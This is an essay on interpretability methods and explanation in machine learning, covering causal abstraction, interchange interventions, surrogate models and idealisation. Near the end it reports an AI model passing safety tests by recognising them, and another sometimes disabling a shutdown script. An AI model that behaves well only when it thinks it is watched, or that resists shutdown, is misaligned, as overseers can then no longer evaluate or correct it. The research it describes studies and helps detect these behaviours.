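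The number of parts a circuit needs also depends on how much of the behaviour it must recover. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that, in an ordinarily trained model with 144 heads, circuits for this task recovered 85 to 90 per cent of the behaviour fairly easily but had to be much larger to recover nearly all of it.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

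Researchers can find the parts that matter to a behaviour and still misunderstand what those parts do. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this with a chip that engineers already understood. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

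Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game, so a neuroscientist might conclude that one of these was a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that are not specific to any game.

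The experiment satisfied Woodward's conditions very well, and the transistor was necessary for Donkey Kong to start. The transistor would presumably pass Craver's test too, since running the game changes its state. The mistake is to infer the transistor's role from the name of the behaviour that stopped. If the transistor belongs to a circuit that adds numbers, its role is to help add them, whether the program uses the sum to move a barrel or to keep score.

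Experiments of this kind might still reveal a function. Jonas and Kording recorded only whether each game started, and they say the results would have been more useful if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. If the chip had been adding numbers, an experimenter who could choose the numbers and measure the sum might well have noticed that one transistor affected only the digit carried to the next column. Wang and colleagues' experiment on position and name resembles this more informative experiment, because it changed *what* a head passed on instead of removing the head.

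### From relevance to role to organisation

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate the claims that the Donkey Kong transistor invites people to confuse. They propose five principles, and add that every inference depends on how researchers make their measurements:

1. Treat the choice of parts, such as neurons, heads or features, as a hypothesis.
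2. Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish a part's *causal relevance* from its *causal role*.
4. Distinguish the roles of the parts from their *organisation*.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and reconsider the choice of parts if necessary.

A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, but that result can fit several accounts of the part's role. When researchers temporarily silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once. When they destroy the region, the birds recover. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts other regions that receive signals from it, so the breakdown does not show that the silenced region produces song. They say that to establish a part's role, researchers should state which operation it performs and predict what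 else will change, and what will stay the same, when they alter it.

We can know what each part of a network does without knowing how the parts are organised. Before a mouse makes a learned movement, neurons in a region on each side of its brain become active in preparation. Each side might maintain this activity independently, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait before the movement. These results suggest that either side can maintain the activity, and that connections between them let one side restore the other's activity.

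The name mover heads and their backups have nearly the same role, since most of the backups can copy the right name. But calling them all "name copiers" would leave out that the backups do most of their copying only when the name movers fail. Removing each group separately, and then both together, would help show how they depend on each other.

Under the fifth principle, the explanation may concern the organisation more than the particular heads. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that some algorithms stay fairly constant during training and across models of different sizes, even when different components carry them out. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, a larger model, and found that a few heads again affected the output directly, but some of them did not attend to either name. The larger model may use the same method with extra parts, or a different method. A list of its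 important heads would not show which, because the two methods could share many heads.

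## Matching a network to a simpler algorithm

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium may choose the right name by the same method even if different attention heads carry it out. To find out, researchers need a description of the method that does not mention heads, and a way to test whether a network follows it. They can write the method as a short algorithm, intervene on both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the two respond in the same way.

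### Causal descriptions at two levels

A single system can have more than one correct causal description. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of computer hardware that operates on bits of memory and the assembly code it runs. An engineer can say that a number in memory changed because certain voltages changed, and a programmer can say that it changed because the code added 1 to it. Both can correctly say what would have happened if something at their own level had been different. The two descriptions are compatible because each state of the program corresponds to a set of hardware states, and putting the hardware into any state in that set has the same effect on what the program does next.

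Some simplified descriptions do not fit the system in this way. In the two-channel network, for example, the effect of setting the sum *s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ to 1 depended on which neuron we set to 1, so no algorithm that uses only *s* can predict it.

*Causal abstraction* is a relation between two causal models that excludes such cases. Suppose we write a network *L* and an algorithm *H* as structural causal models. We then need a mapping τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a mapping ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. *H* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

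τ(state of *L* after *i*) = state of *H* after ω(*i*)

We can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm. Both must give the same answer. The variable *s* fails this test because two interventions on the network both translate to "set *s* to 1" but have different results.

Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition of this kind in 2017 and called it an *exact transformation*. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced stricter versions. In one, *constructive abstraction*, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none. Because networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also let researchers redescribe the network in new coordinates before forming the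 groups.

### An interchange intervention

The Stanford AI Lab explains how to test for causal abstraction with the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network always gives the right total, and a researcher thinks it uses this algorithm:

*S* = *x*₁ + *x*₂

total = *S* + *x*₃

She picks a part of the network that might hold *S*. She also picks a *base* input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a *source* input, such as (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, *S* is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. If she runs the algorithm on the base but sets *S* to 9, the total is 9 + 3 = 12.

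She then does the same with the network by patching the chosen part's activations from the source run into a run on the base. If that part holds *S*, the output should be 12. This is an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching in which the expected output comes from an algorithm.

An output of 12 excludes several other possibilities. If the chosen part had no effect, the output would stay at 6. If the part held only the third number, the output would be 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, and if it held the whole total, the output would be 15. But an output of 12 does not show that the network adds the *first* two numbers. Each number in the source is 3 more than the corresponding number in the base, so patching the sum of any two numbers would raise the total from 6 to 12. With the Stanford AI Lab's own base input, (1, 3, 5), the three algorithms give different predictions:

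| Numbers added first | Base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6) | Base (1, 3, 5), source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| First and third | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Second and third | 11 + 1 = 12 | 11 + 1 = 12 |

A researcher therefore needs many pairs of inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of the algorithm's predictions that come true:

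accuracy = (interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (interventions tested)

If the outputs match in 940 of 1,000 tests, the interchange intervention accuracy is 94 per cent. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score below 100 per cent on these tests, because it may reach its answers by a different method than the simpler algorithm does.

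Millière and Buckner describe research on large language models as aiming for *approximate* causal abstraction. How good the approximation looks depends on which interventions a researcher samples and how she summarises the errors. Interchange intervention accuracy is an average, so it can hide rare failures, as the average score for the names circuit did. Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern proposed using the largest error instead.

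### When no single neuron holds the variable

Suppose that the adding network has two hidden neurons:

*a* = 2*S* + *x*₃

*b* = *S* + 2*x*₃

total = (*a* + *b*) / 3

For the base (1, 2, 3), *a* and *b* are both 9. For the source (4, 5, 6), *a* is 24 and *b* is 21. Patching *a* alone gives (24 + 9) / 3 = 11, patching *b* alone gives (9 + 21) / 3 = 10, and patching both gives 15. None of these patches gives 12, so a researcher who tried only these might conclude that the network does not compute *S*.

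But she can also describe the same two neurons in new coordinates:

*S* = (2*a* − *b*) / 3

*x*₃ = (2*b* − *a*) / 3

Now she can set *S* to 9, leave *x*₃ at 3 and translate back. This makes *a* 21 and *b* 15, and the total is 36 / 3 = 12.

In a real network, nobody knows the right coordinates in advance. Atticus Geiger and others therefore developed *distributed alignment search*, which finds them by training a rotation of the activation space so that patching in the rotated coordinates produces the algorithm's predicted outputs as often as possible. The researcher then measures the accuracy on examples held out from training.

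*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes how this worked on a task that psychologists have also given to children and chimpanzees. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that stood for the two comparisons, but the algorithm fitted the network after they rotated the coordinates of a layer.

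### How many explanations fit one network?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check a very large number of candidate explanations. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

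They first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, and found 85 subnetworks that always gave the right answer. They then tried to label each neuron in these subnetworks with a logical operation such as "and" or "or", accepting a labelling only if each neuron's value followed from the values of the neurons feeding into it. On average, each subnetwork had 535.8 acceptable labellings, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

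Many simpler algorithms can match the same network partly because someone has to decide which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "or" if we count activations above 0.5 as true, but "and" if we set the threshold at 1.5. The rest of the network may rule out one of these readings, but more than one labelling of the whole subnetwork may still be possible.

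Méloux and colleagues also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of labelled subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out many of the larger subnetworks. The median number of ways to match an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled subnetwork. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four operations.

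These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if one layer computes *S* and the next layer passes it on, patching either layer can give 12, and both layers do hold *S*. Exclusive or also has only four basic inputs, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. A language model handles vastly more inputs, and these might rule out most of the alternatives.

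Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in large models, but say someone has to show this. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, and found 3,209 working subnetworks in its last few small layers alone. However we count the explanations of the small network, two different algorithms fitted it perfectly, so a perfect score does not prove that a network uses the algorithm the researcher tested.

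### When the mapping does the work

A network may fit even more algorithms if researchers can use any mapping they like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, which may be infinite.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
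3. In every layer, some possible activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network does the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for most networks that people study, although they note that the second and third can fail.

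The adding network shows roughly how the proof works. Because every input produces different activations, the mapping can recover the input (1, 2, 3) from the activations. It can then calculate *S* = 3 itself, put this value in one coordinate and keep the remaining information in others. By the third assumption, some activations lead to an output of 12, so when the researcher changes *S* to 9, the mapping can turn the new coordinates into those activations. The network passes the test regardless of how it adds numbers, and it would also pass a test of the algorithm that adds the second and third numbers first.

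The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one by training. They used Pythia models and a task like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the person giving something away was the first or the second person named. The mapping was a neural network that can run both forwards and backwards. With it, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

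The theorem does not predict this result, because the random models violate its fifth assumption. A likely explanation is that the mapping itself learned the task. Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping to make each model's output match the algorithm's, so it could learn which activations would make even a random model produce "Mary".

They also followed a Pythia model with 410 million parameters through training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer mapping gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage. When they allowed only linear mappings, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Even the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model did on the ordinary task, so it may have learned part of the task too.

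The choice of mapping also changed where in the network the algorithm seemed to be. On the task with two pairs of objects, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer with linear mappings, but not with a more powerful mapping. A researcher who used only linear mappings might conclude that the separate comparisons are no longer there. Even the more powerful mapping did not fit every algorithm. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for an algorithm that simply stores the first object and then computes the answer, probably because the mapping was still too small.

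Tests on random networks had already shown weaknesses in probes and sparse autoencoders. These experiments show that intervening on a network does not remove the problem if the researcher can train a powerful mapping to make the interventions succeed.

Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988. He argued that if any mapping between physical states and program states is enough for a system to run a program, then an ordinary object such as a rock runs every simple program. David Chalmers replied that a system runs a program only if its parts affect one another as the program's parts do. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, because it applies even to mappings that meet causal requirements like Chalmers's.

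### What could justify a limit on the mapping?

One response is to allow only linear mappings. This makes sense because each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a variable lies along a direction in one layer, neurons in the next layer can use it directly. They can't do that with a variable that takes an eight-layer network to extract. A mapping that complicated is also a second neural network that we would have to explain.

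But researchers who find a variable by assuming that it is encoded linearly cannot then treat their success as independent evidence that it is. Sutter and colleagues' results on Pythia incline them towards the linear assumption, but they admit that they cannot justify this formally. The assumption is also known to fail for some small networks trained to repeat sequences, which use a vector's direction to record a symbol and the vector's size to record the symbol's position. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model has been shown to encode a causal variable non-linearly. If one does, a rule that allows only linear encodings would make researchers miss the variable.

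Even a very simple mapping can supply a step that the network doesn't perform. Suppose that the hidden layer of an adding network only copies the three inputs, and the output neuron adds all three at once. A researcher groups the first two hidden neurons and calls their sum *S*. When she copies 4 and 5 into them during the run on (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is also the output the algorithm gives. Every other interchange intervention on *S* also succeeds. But she could have grouped the second and third neurons instead, and the algorithm that adds those two numbers first would also have a perfect score.

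No neuron in this network holds the sum of only two numbers; the mapping computes that sum. So limiting complexity is not enough. We should also ask which steps of the algorithm the network carries out and which the mapping does. Here it would be more informative to say that the hidden layer stores the three numbers and the output neuron adds them.

Researchers can sometimes avoid searching for a mapping by choosing one before they train the network. The Stanford AI Lab describes a method that trains a network to give the right answers both to ordinary inputs and after interchange interventions on a part chosen in advance. This rules out the objection that the researchers picked the mapping afterwards to fit the network. The method does not help with a model that someone else has already trained and that must stay unchanged.

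Geiger, Harding and Icard are more permissive. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some mapping satisfies the definition, because anyone who has the mapping can control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they hold that not every algorithm implemented in this sense is a good explanation of what the network does.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a circuit for the task with two pairs. One part of the circuit compares the objects in the first pair. Another part works out the whole answer in one step, and the circuit outputs that answer. No part compares the objects in the second pair, but a mapping can recover this comparison from the other two results. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "alike", the second pair must match too. Under this mapping, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately.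 They accept that many people will not want to say that it does, and think that such intuitions are really about what makes an explanation good. They find it hard to imagine what more we could demand if we wanted to explain only one fixed behaviour of one system at one time.

This seems to concede too much. The circuit never uses its comparison of the first pair. Someone who knew only the algorithm would expect the circuit to give wrong answers if that comparison went wrong, but its answers would not change. Whether they would change is an ordinary what-if question about one circuit at one time. An interventionist therefore has a reason to prefer variables that later steps of the system use, even before considering new inputs.

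Geiger, Harding and Icard are more convincing about new inputs. Suppose a child does the task correctly with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying she compares the objects within each pair. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to succeed with arrows. This prediction is reasonable only if she can compare arrows in the same way. A mapping that has little to do with how a system works gives us no reason to expect the system to treat new inputs like the old ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped to predict how language models would handle variations of a task. For example, a model that can say whether a price lies between two numbers might be asked the same question in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

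Sutter and colleagues found that new inputs can also reveal when a mapping has itself learned the task. Their powerful mapping had low accuracy on test sentences that contained none of the names used in training. The same kind of mapping had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so ordinary test examples were not enough to reveal the problem. Researchers should choose inputs that differ in ways the mapping could not have memorised. Even these inputs will not always distinguish between the algorithms. For the network that copies its inputs, every way of grouping two numbers makes correct predictions for any numbers.

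Another response, which Méloux and colleagues consider in their study of small networks, is to accept several explanations. They doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, since it would be strange to reject a completely different one only because it involves one more neuron. Perhaps people need explanations only for prediction and control, in which case several may be equally good. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions.

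This is reasonable for the network that copies its inputs, as long as nobody claims that the network really adds the first two numbers before the third. It is riskier when rival explanations agree only on the tested inputs. In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues point out that such explanations can differ arbitrarily on new inputs. A developer who uses one of them to choose which neurons to change might get the result she expects in every test, but a different result once people start using the model. Before she changes anything, she should look for an input on which the explanations differ, as the three ways of adding did on (1, 3, 5).

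## How far explanations may simplify, and what they tell us about the world

An algorithm with one intermediate variable can match the behaviour of a network with thousands of neurons, but it leaves out nearly everything the network does to produce that behaviour. Some explanations also describe a network in ways that are strictly false. Scientists simplify in both ways when they model gases or planets, and philosophers have long asked how we can still learn from such models about their *targets*, the things they represent.

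### What makes a model a model of something

A network's internal states may represent things because of the network's training and the way later layers use them, whereas people build a scientific model and decide what it stands for. Ronald Giere held that a model represents its target by being similar to it in certain respects. A map of an underground railway, for example, is similar to the railway in the order of its stations, though not in the distances between them. Nelson Goodman had already raised a difficulty for views of this kind in 1968. If the map is similar to the railway, the railway is equally similar to the map, but the railway does not represent the map. Two copies of the map are also much more similar to each other than either is to the railway, yet neither represents the other.

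Giere later said that a model represents something because a person uses it to do so for some purpose. This explains why a map represents a railway and not the reverse. It also allows for mistakes, since a map with one station on the wrong line can still be similar to the railway in other respects. But on this view, the person's purpose mostly determines what the model represents, and similarity mainly explains why some maps are better than others.

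Other philosophers hold that a model represents its target by sharing its structure. In the strictest version, each part of the map corresponds to exactly one part of the railway, and parts of the map are connected exactly when the corresponding parts of the railway are. This relation also holds in both directions, and it also makes mistakes hard to account for, because a map that omits one connection no longer has the railway's structure and so would not represent it at all. Defenders of the view therefore accept looser or one-way correspondences. But if these are too loose, they have the same problem as the flexible mappings that could fit almost any algorithm to almost any network.

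In 2004 Mauricio Suárez proposed that a model represents its target if people use it to stand for the target and it allows a competent, informed user to draw inferences about the target. This account handles both difficulties easily. Passengers draw conclusions about the railway from the map, not the reverse, and they draw some false conclusions when the map is inaccurate. But the account does not explain why so many of their conclusions are true. To explain that, we still have to examine how the map resembles the railway or shares its structure.

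The account of representation we choose affects what we say about learned models. Sullivan discusses a network that detects melanoma in photographs. Its developers trained it on resized and altered images, which it receives as arrays of red, green and blue values. Networks like it may also rely on loose correlations instead of causes. Sullivan argues that if a model must be similar to its target to help us understand it, such networks may fail to give understanding even if their opacity does no harm. On Suárez's account, the network might represent skin lesions well enough, because doctors can infer from its output that a lesion is probably cancerous, although this inference does not tell them why.

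### The ideal gas law

The *ideal gas law* relates the pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* moles of gas (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules):

*pV* = *nRT*

where *R* is a constant. Physicists can derive it by assuming that the molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false of every real gas. Leaving out the colour of the container is a mere omission, whereas these assumptions are *idealisations*, meaning deliberate misstatements about the target.

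We can see how much they matter by comparing the law with van der Waals's equation, which corrects for both:

(*p* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

Here *a* depends on how strongly the molecules attract one another and *b* on how much room they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin (27°C) in a 25-litre container, the ideal law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar and van der Waals's equation gives 0.994. In half a litre, the ideal law gives about 50 bar and van der Waals's equation about 40.

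So in the large container the false assumptions hardly affect the pressure. The philosopher Michael Strevens argues that we learn from such an idealisation that the size of the molecules and the forces between them make no real difference to what we are explaining. The law also lets us correctly answer many what-if questions, for example that halving the volume of a thin gas at constant temperature will double its pressure.

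The same idealisation would make other explanations fail. Carbon dioxide turns to liquid when we cool and compress it enough because its molecules attract one another. Without that attraction, it would remain a gas. Whether a false assumption is harmless therefore depends on the question. Physicists can use the ideal gas law safely because they know roughly where it fails.

### Fitting a simple model near one input

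Many methods in explainable AI explain a complex model by building a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates it. The best known is probably LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes how it works. LIME takes the input to be explained and makes many altered versions of it, for example by covering parts of a photograph in grey or changing the salary on a loan application. It runs the original model on each version, then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the versions most like the original input. In outline, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

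Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the original model and the sum runs over the altered inputs *z*. The weight π(*z*) is large for inputs close to the original, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features that *g* uses.

To illustrate this with the small mammogram classifier, we keep the dark share of the image at 0.4 and vary only the white share *w*, which is 0.5 in the original image. The table shows the score for "dense" minus the score for "not dense", along with two straight lines fitted to this difference. One line uses only the three values of *w* nearest the original, and the other uses all five. We weight the values in each fit equally to keep the arithmetic simple.

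| *w* | Network | Line from three values | Line from five values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The line from three values, *w* − 0.2, matches the network exactly near the original image. But, like the gradient, it puts the label change at 0.2 instead of 0.33. The line from five values, 1.4*w* − 0.44, is slightly wrong almost everywhere but puts the change at 0.31. The less accurate surrogate is therefore better for answering the radiologist's question. Neither line contains anything that corresponds to the network's two neurons.

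In Fleisher's main example of LIME's usefulness, a classifier was good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on snow in the background, which tended to appear with wolves in its training photographs. Anyone who knew this could predict that the classifier would do badly on wolves photographed on grass.

### Idealisation or rationalisation?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions, partly because explanations of this kind "must be wrong". Boris Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they offer "fool's gold", since the reasons they give need not be the ones that produced the output. Fleisher calls this the *rationalization objection* and sets it out as follows:

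1. The surrogate does not compute the same function as the original model.
2. The surrogate does not match the original model's outputs perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably gives no significant understanding.
4. So such explanations give no significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. Scientists gain understanding from idealised models that misdescribe their targets, and he thinks we should treat a surrogate as an idealised model of another model. The ideal gas law has both defects when applied to carbon dioxide, but it still helps us understand the pressure in a large container. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) likewise answers Rudin by pointing out that deliberate distortions are common in the natural sciences. In the abstract of his talk *Idealization and Explainable AI*, Fleisher says that LIME's idealisations leave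 out causally unimportant features and highlight the patterns that matter to the output.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects surrogates simply because they are false, but it does not show that a particular surrogate is a good idealisation. Physicists can check the ideal gas law against van der Waals's equation and against real gases, so they know when to stop using it. A person who receives an explanation from LIME may not know how far from the original input it holds. LIME warns its user when it cannot find a surrogate that matches the model reasonably well. But a close match on photographs with grey patches may be poor evidence of how the classifier treats ordinary photographs, since its training data may have contained no grey patches.

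Fleisher sets a limit on simplification. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was too low, he says, her income must really have driven the decision. Suppose the model actually relied on her postcode, and the surrogate used her income instead because poorer applicants tend to live in certain areas. The surrogate might match the model's decisions very well but still be wrong about why she was refused. In the wolf case, the surrogate was wrong about how the classifier combined its inputs but right that the snow mattered. A surrogate seems to be a useful idealisation, rather than a rationalisation, when it correctly identifies what mattered to the decision, and no general measure of how well it matches the model will show whether it does.

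Rudin also argues that, for many tasks, a model simple enough to understand directly is about as accurate as a neural network. This argument does not depend on whether surrogates can explain. Fleisher agrees that we have strong reason to use the simpler model in those cases. But many developers think networks are much more accurate at tasks such as translation and image recognition, so surrogates may still be needed there.

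### Truth or use

A useful surrogate would not satisfy Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025). *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that a network which generalises to new inputs already contains an explanation of its behaviour, namely the computations it has learned to perform, and that researchers can extract it. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it produces the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the network's. LIME's linear models could be behaviourally faithful at best, because they have no intermediate steps.

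Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanations in mechanistic interpretability must be *ontic*, meaning that they describe things that really exist in the network. They contrast these with *epistemic* explanations, which may use idealisations to make something easier to understand or predict. They also accept that the best explanation depends on what people already understand and what they want to do. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer it. So researchers may leave out a great deal, as long as the steps they do describe really occur in the network.

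Their formal definition doesn't quite capture this, because it measures explanatory faithfulness by how closely the activations an explanation gives match the network's activations on a set of inputs. An explanation that gives the two-channel network's output as 2*h*₂ would count as perfectly faithful, although the second neuron has no effect on the output. Elsewhere they require an explanation to match the network's *causal* structure, which would exclude this one.

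In the same year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now prefers to judge research by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a goal researchers cannot yet test directly, such as making future AI systems safe.

The post's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour fell to 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing safety tests. According to the post, this was because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on the same case, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

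The team applies the same standard to its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with few features, but later found it hard to say what a smaller reconstruction error showed. It learned more from testing a prediction that could fail, which was that a probe built from a few interpretable features would work better than other probes on unfamiliar kinds of data. This prediction turned out to be mostly false. The team still thinks sparse autoencoders are good for finding things in a model that nobody expected.

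The two views count different things as failure. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation fails if it predicts the right outputs by the wrong steps. Their project would fail if networks relied heavily on *alien concepts*, their term for concepts that affect a network's behaviour but that no human could understand. They conjecture, without argument, that there are few or none of these. For the Google DeepMind team, a project is in trouble if its researchers make a real effort and still can't find a task on which their insights help, and a method fails if a simpler one works equally well. For instance, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused by conflicting instructions. Once the prompt stated that shutting down took priority, the model always complied, so the team did not study its activations.

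A forum critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that judging research by such measures favours whatever improves the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The team acknowledges this risk, giving the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes "I should lie now", which could do very well on a test set but miss real deception. The team also accepts tasks that test understanding. In one study, for example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to discover it, which requires finding out something true about the model.

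Practical success can also depend on the kind of truth Ayonrinde and Jaburi want. The 8 per cent figure is useful because it is supposed to show how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it does not suspect a test. But if the direction the researchers subtracted also made the model more cautious in general, subtracting it may have caused the misbehaviour by making the model less cautious, and the figure would not show this. To trust the figure, the researchers need to know what the direction does.

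### Opacity and link uncertainty

Doctors may want to use the melanoma network to learn about melanoma, but even a perfectly faithful explanation of the network would explain only the network. In a 2022 paper, Emily Sullivan argued that *link uncertainty*, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to learning about the disease. She defined it as a lack of evidence "supporting the link that connects the model to the target phenomenon" (quoted in Beisbart, *Digging deeper with deep learning?*). On this view, scientists can learn from a model they do not understand, provided other research shows how it is connected to the world.

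One of her cases is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from patients' electronic health records. It predicts many diseases quite well, so the records presumably contain some of their causes, or at least signs of them. If it predicts that a patient will develop diabetes, her doctor has good reason to expect diabetes, but does not know which entries in her record led to the prediction, or why she in particular is at risk.

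Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that Sullivan does not consider *how-actually* explanations, which state how something came about and not just how it could have. Beisbart accepts that a model such as Deep Patient can improve *objectual* understanding, a grasp of how things in some domain are connected, because even correlations are connections. But he thinks understanding *why* the patient has diabetes requires more.

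The explanation can also come from somewhere other than the model, even when there is strong evidence for the link. *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning* (Buijsman 2023) discusses PkANN, a network that predicts how matter is distributed through the universe. Its developers trained it on simulations based on the laws of physics, and its results differ from the simulations' by less than 1 per cent. Cosmologists can use it to find which values of certain physical quantities would lead to the distribution we observe. Buijsman argues that the physics behind the simulations explains this distribution, and that PkANN only makes the calculation faster. Anyone who had PkANN without the physics could not say why matter is distributed as it is.

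### Beisbart's conditions

Beisbart asks what it would take for a scientist who has only trained and run a network to understand why its prediction came true. He draws on several theories of understanding to arrive at these conditions:

1. There is an explanation, which contains something like a law, a cause, a mechanism or a unifying pattern, and no irrelevant information.
2. The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
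3. The scientist accepts it.
4. The scientist can use it to draw inferences, including about what would have happened if things had been slightly different.
5. The scientist has good reason to accept it.

His main example is a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading European forecasting model, although their developers used almost no scientific knowledge of the weather. We can write a forecast as an argument with two premises: the temperature and other quantities have certain values now, and later values depend on them as the network's function specifies. The predicted values follow. This looks like one of Hempel's deductions, but the second premise is not a known law and does not describe any known mechanism. It might break down into premises that describe known mechanisms, but nobody can tell without knowing more about what the networks compute.

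An ordinary weather simulation can also be written as an argument, but programmers put the laws of fluid motion into it. A person who can't follow its billions of steps can still know which laws it relies on. So Sullivan is right that a computation too long to survey need not prevent understanding. In Beisbart's view, the obstacle to understanding the networks is that scientists lack a description of what they do in terms of air, water and heat.

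A forecaster could still use the networks to answer what-if questions by changing the input and running them again. Beisbart doubts that this satisfies the fourth condition. One reason is that the ability would belong to the forecaster and the computer together, whereas the question is what the forecaster understands. This seems a little strict, since meteorologists also need computers to work out what their own equations imply. His other, better reason is that the forecaster's answers would not come from an explanation she has, so she would know *that* the rain would have stopped sooner in drier air without knowing why.

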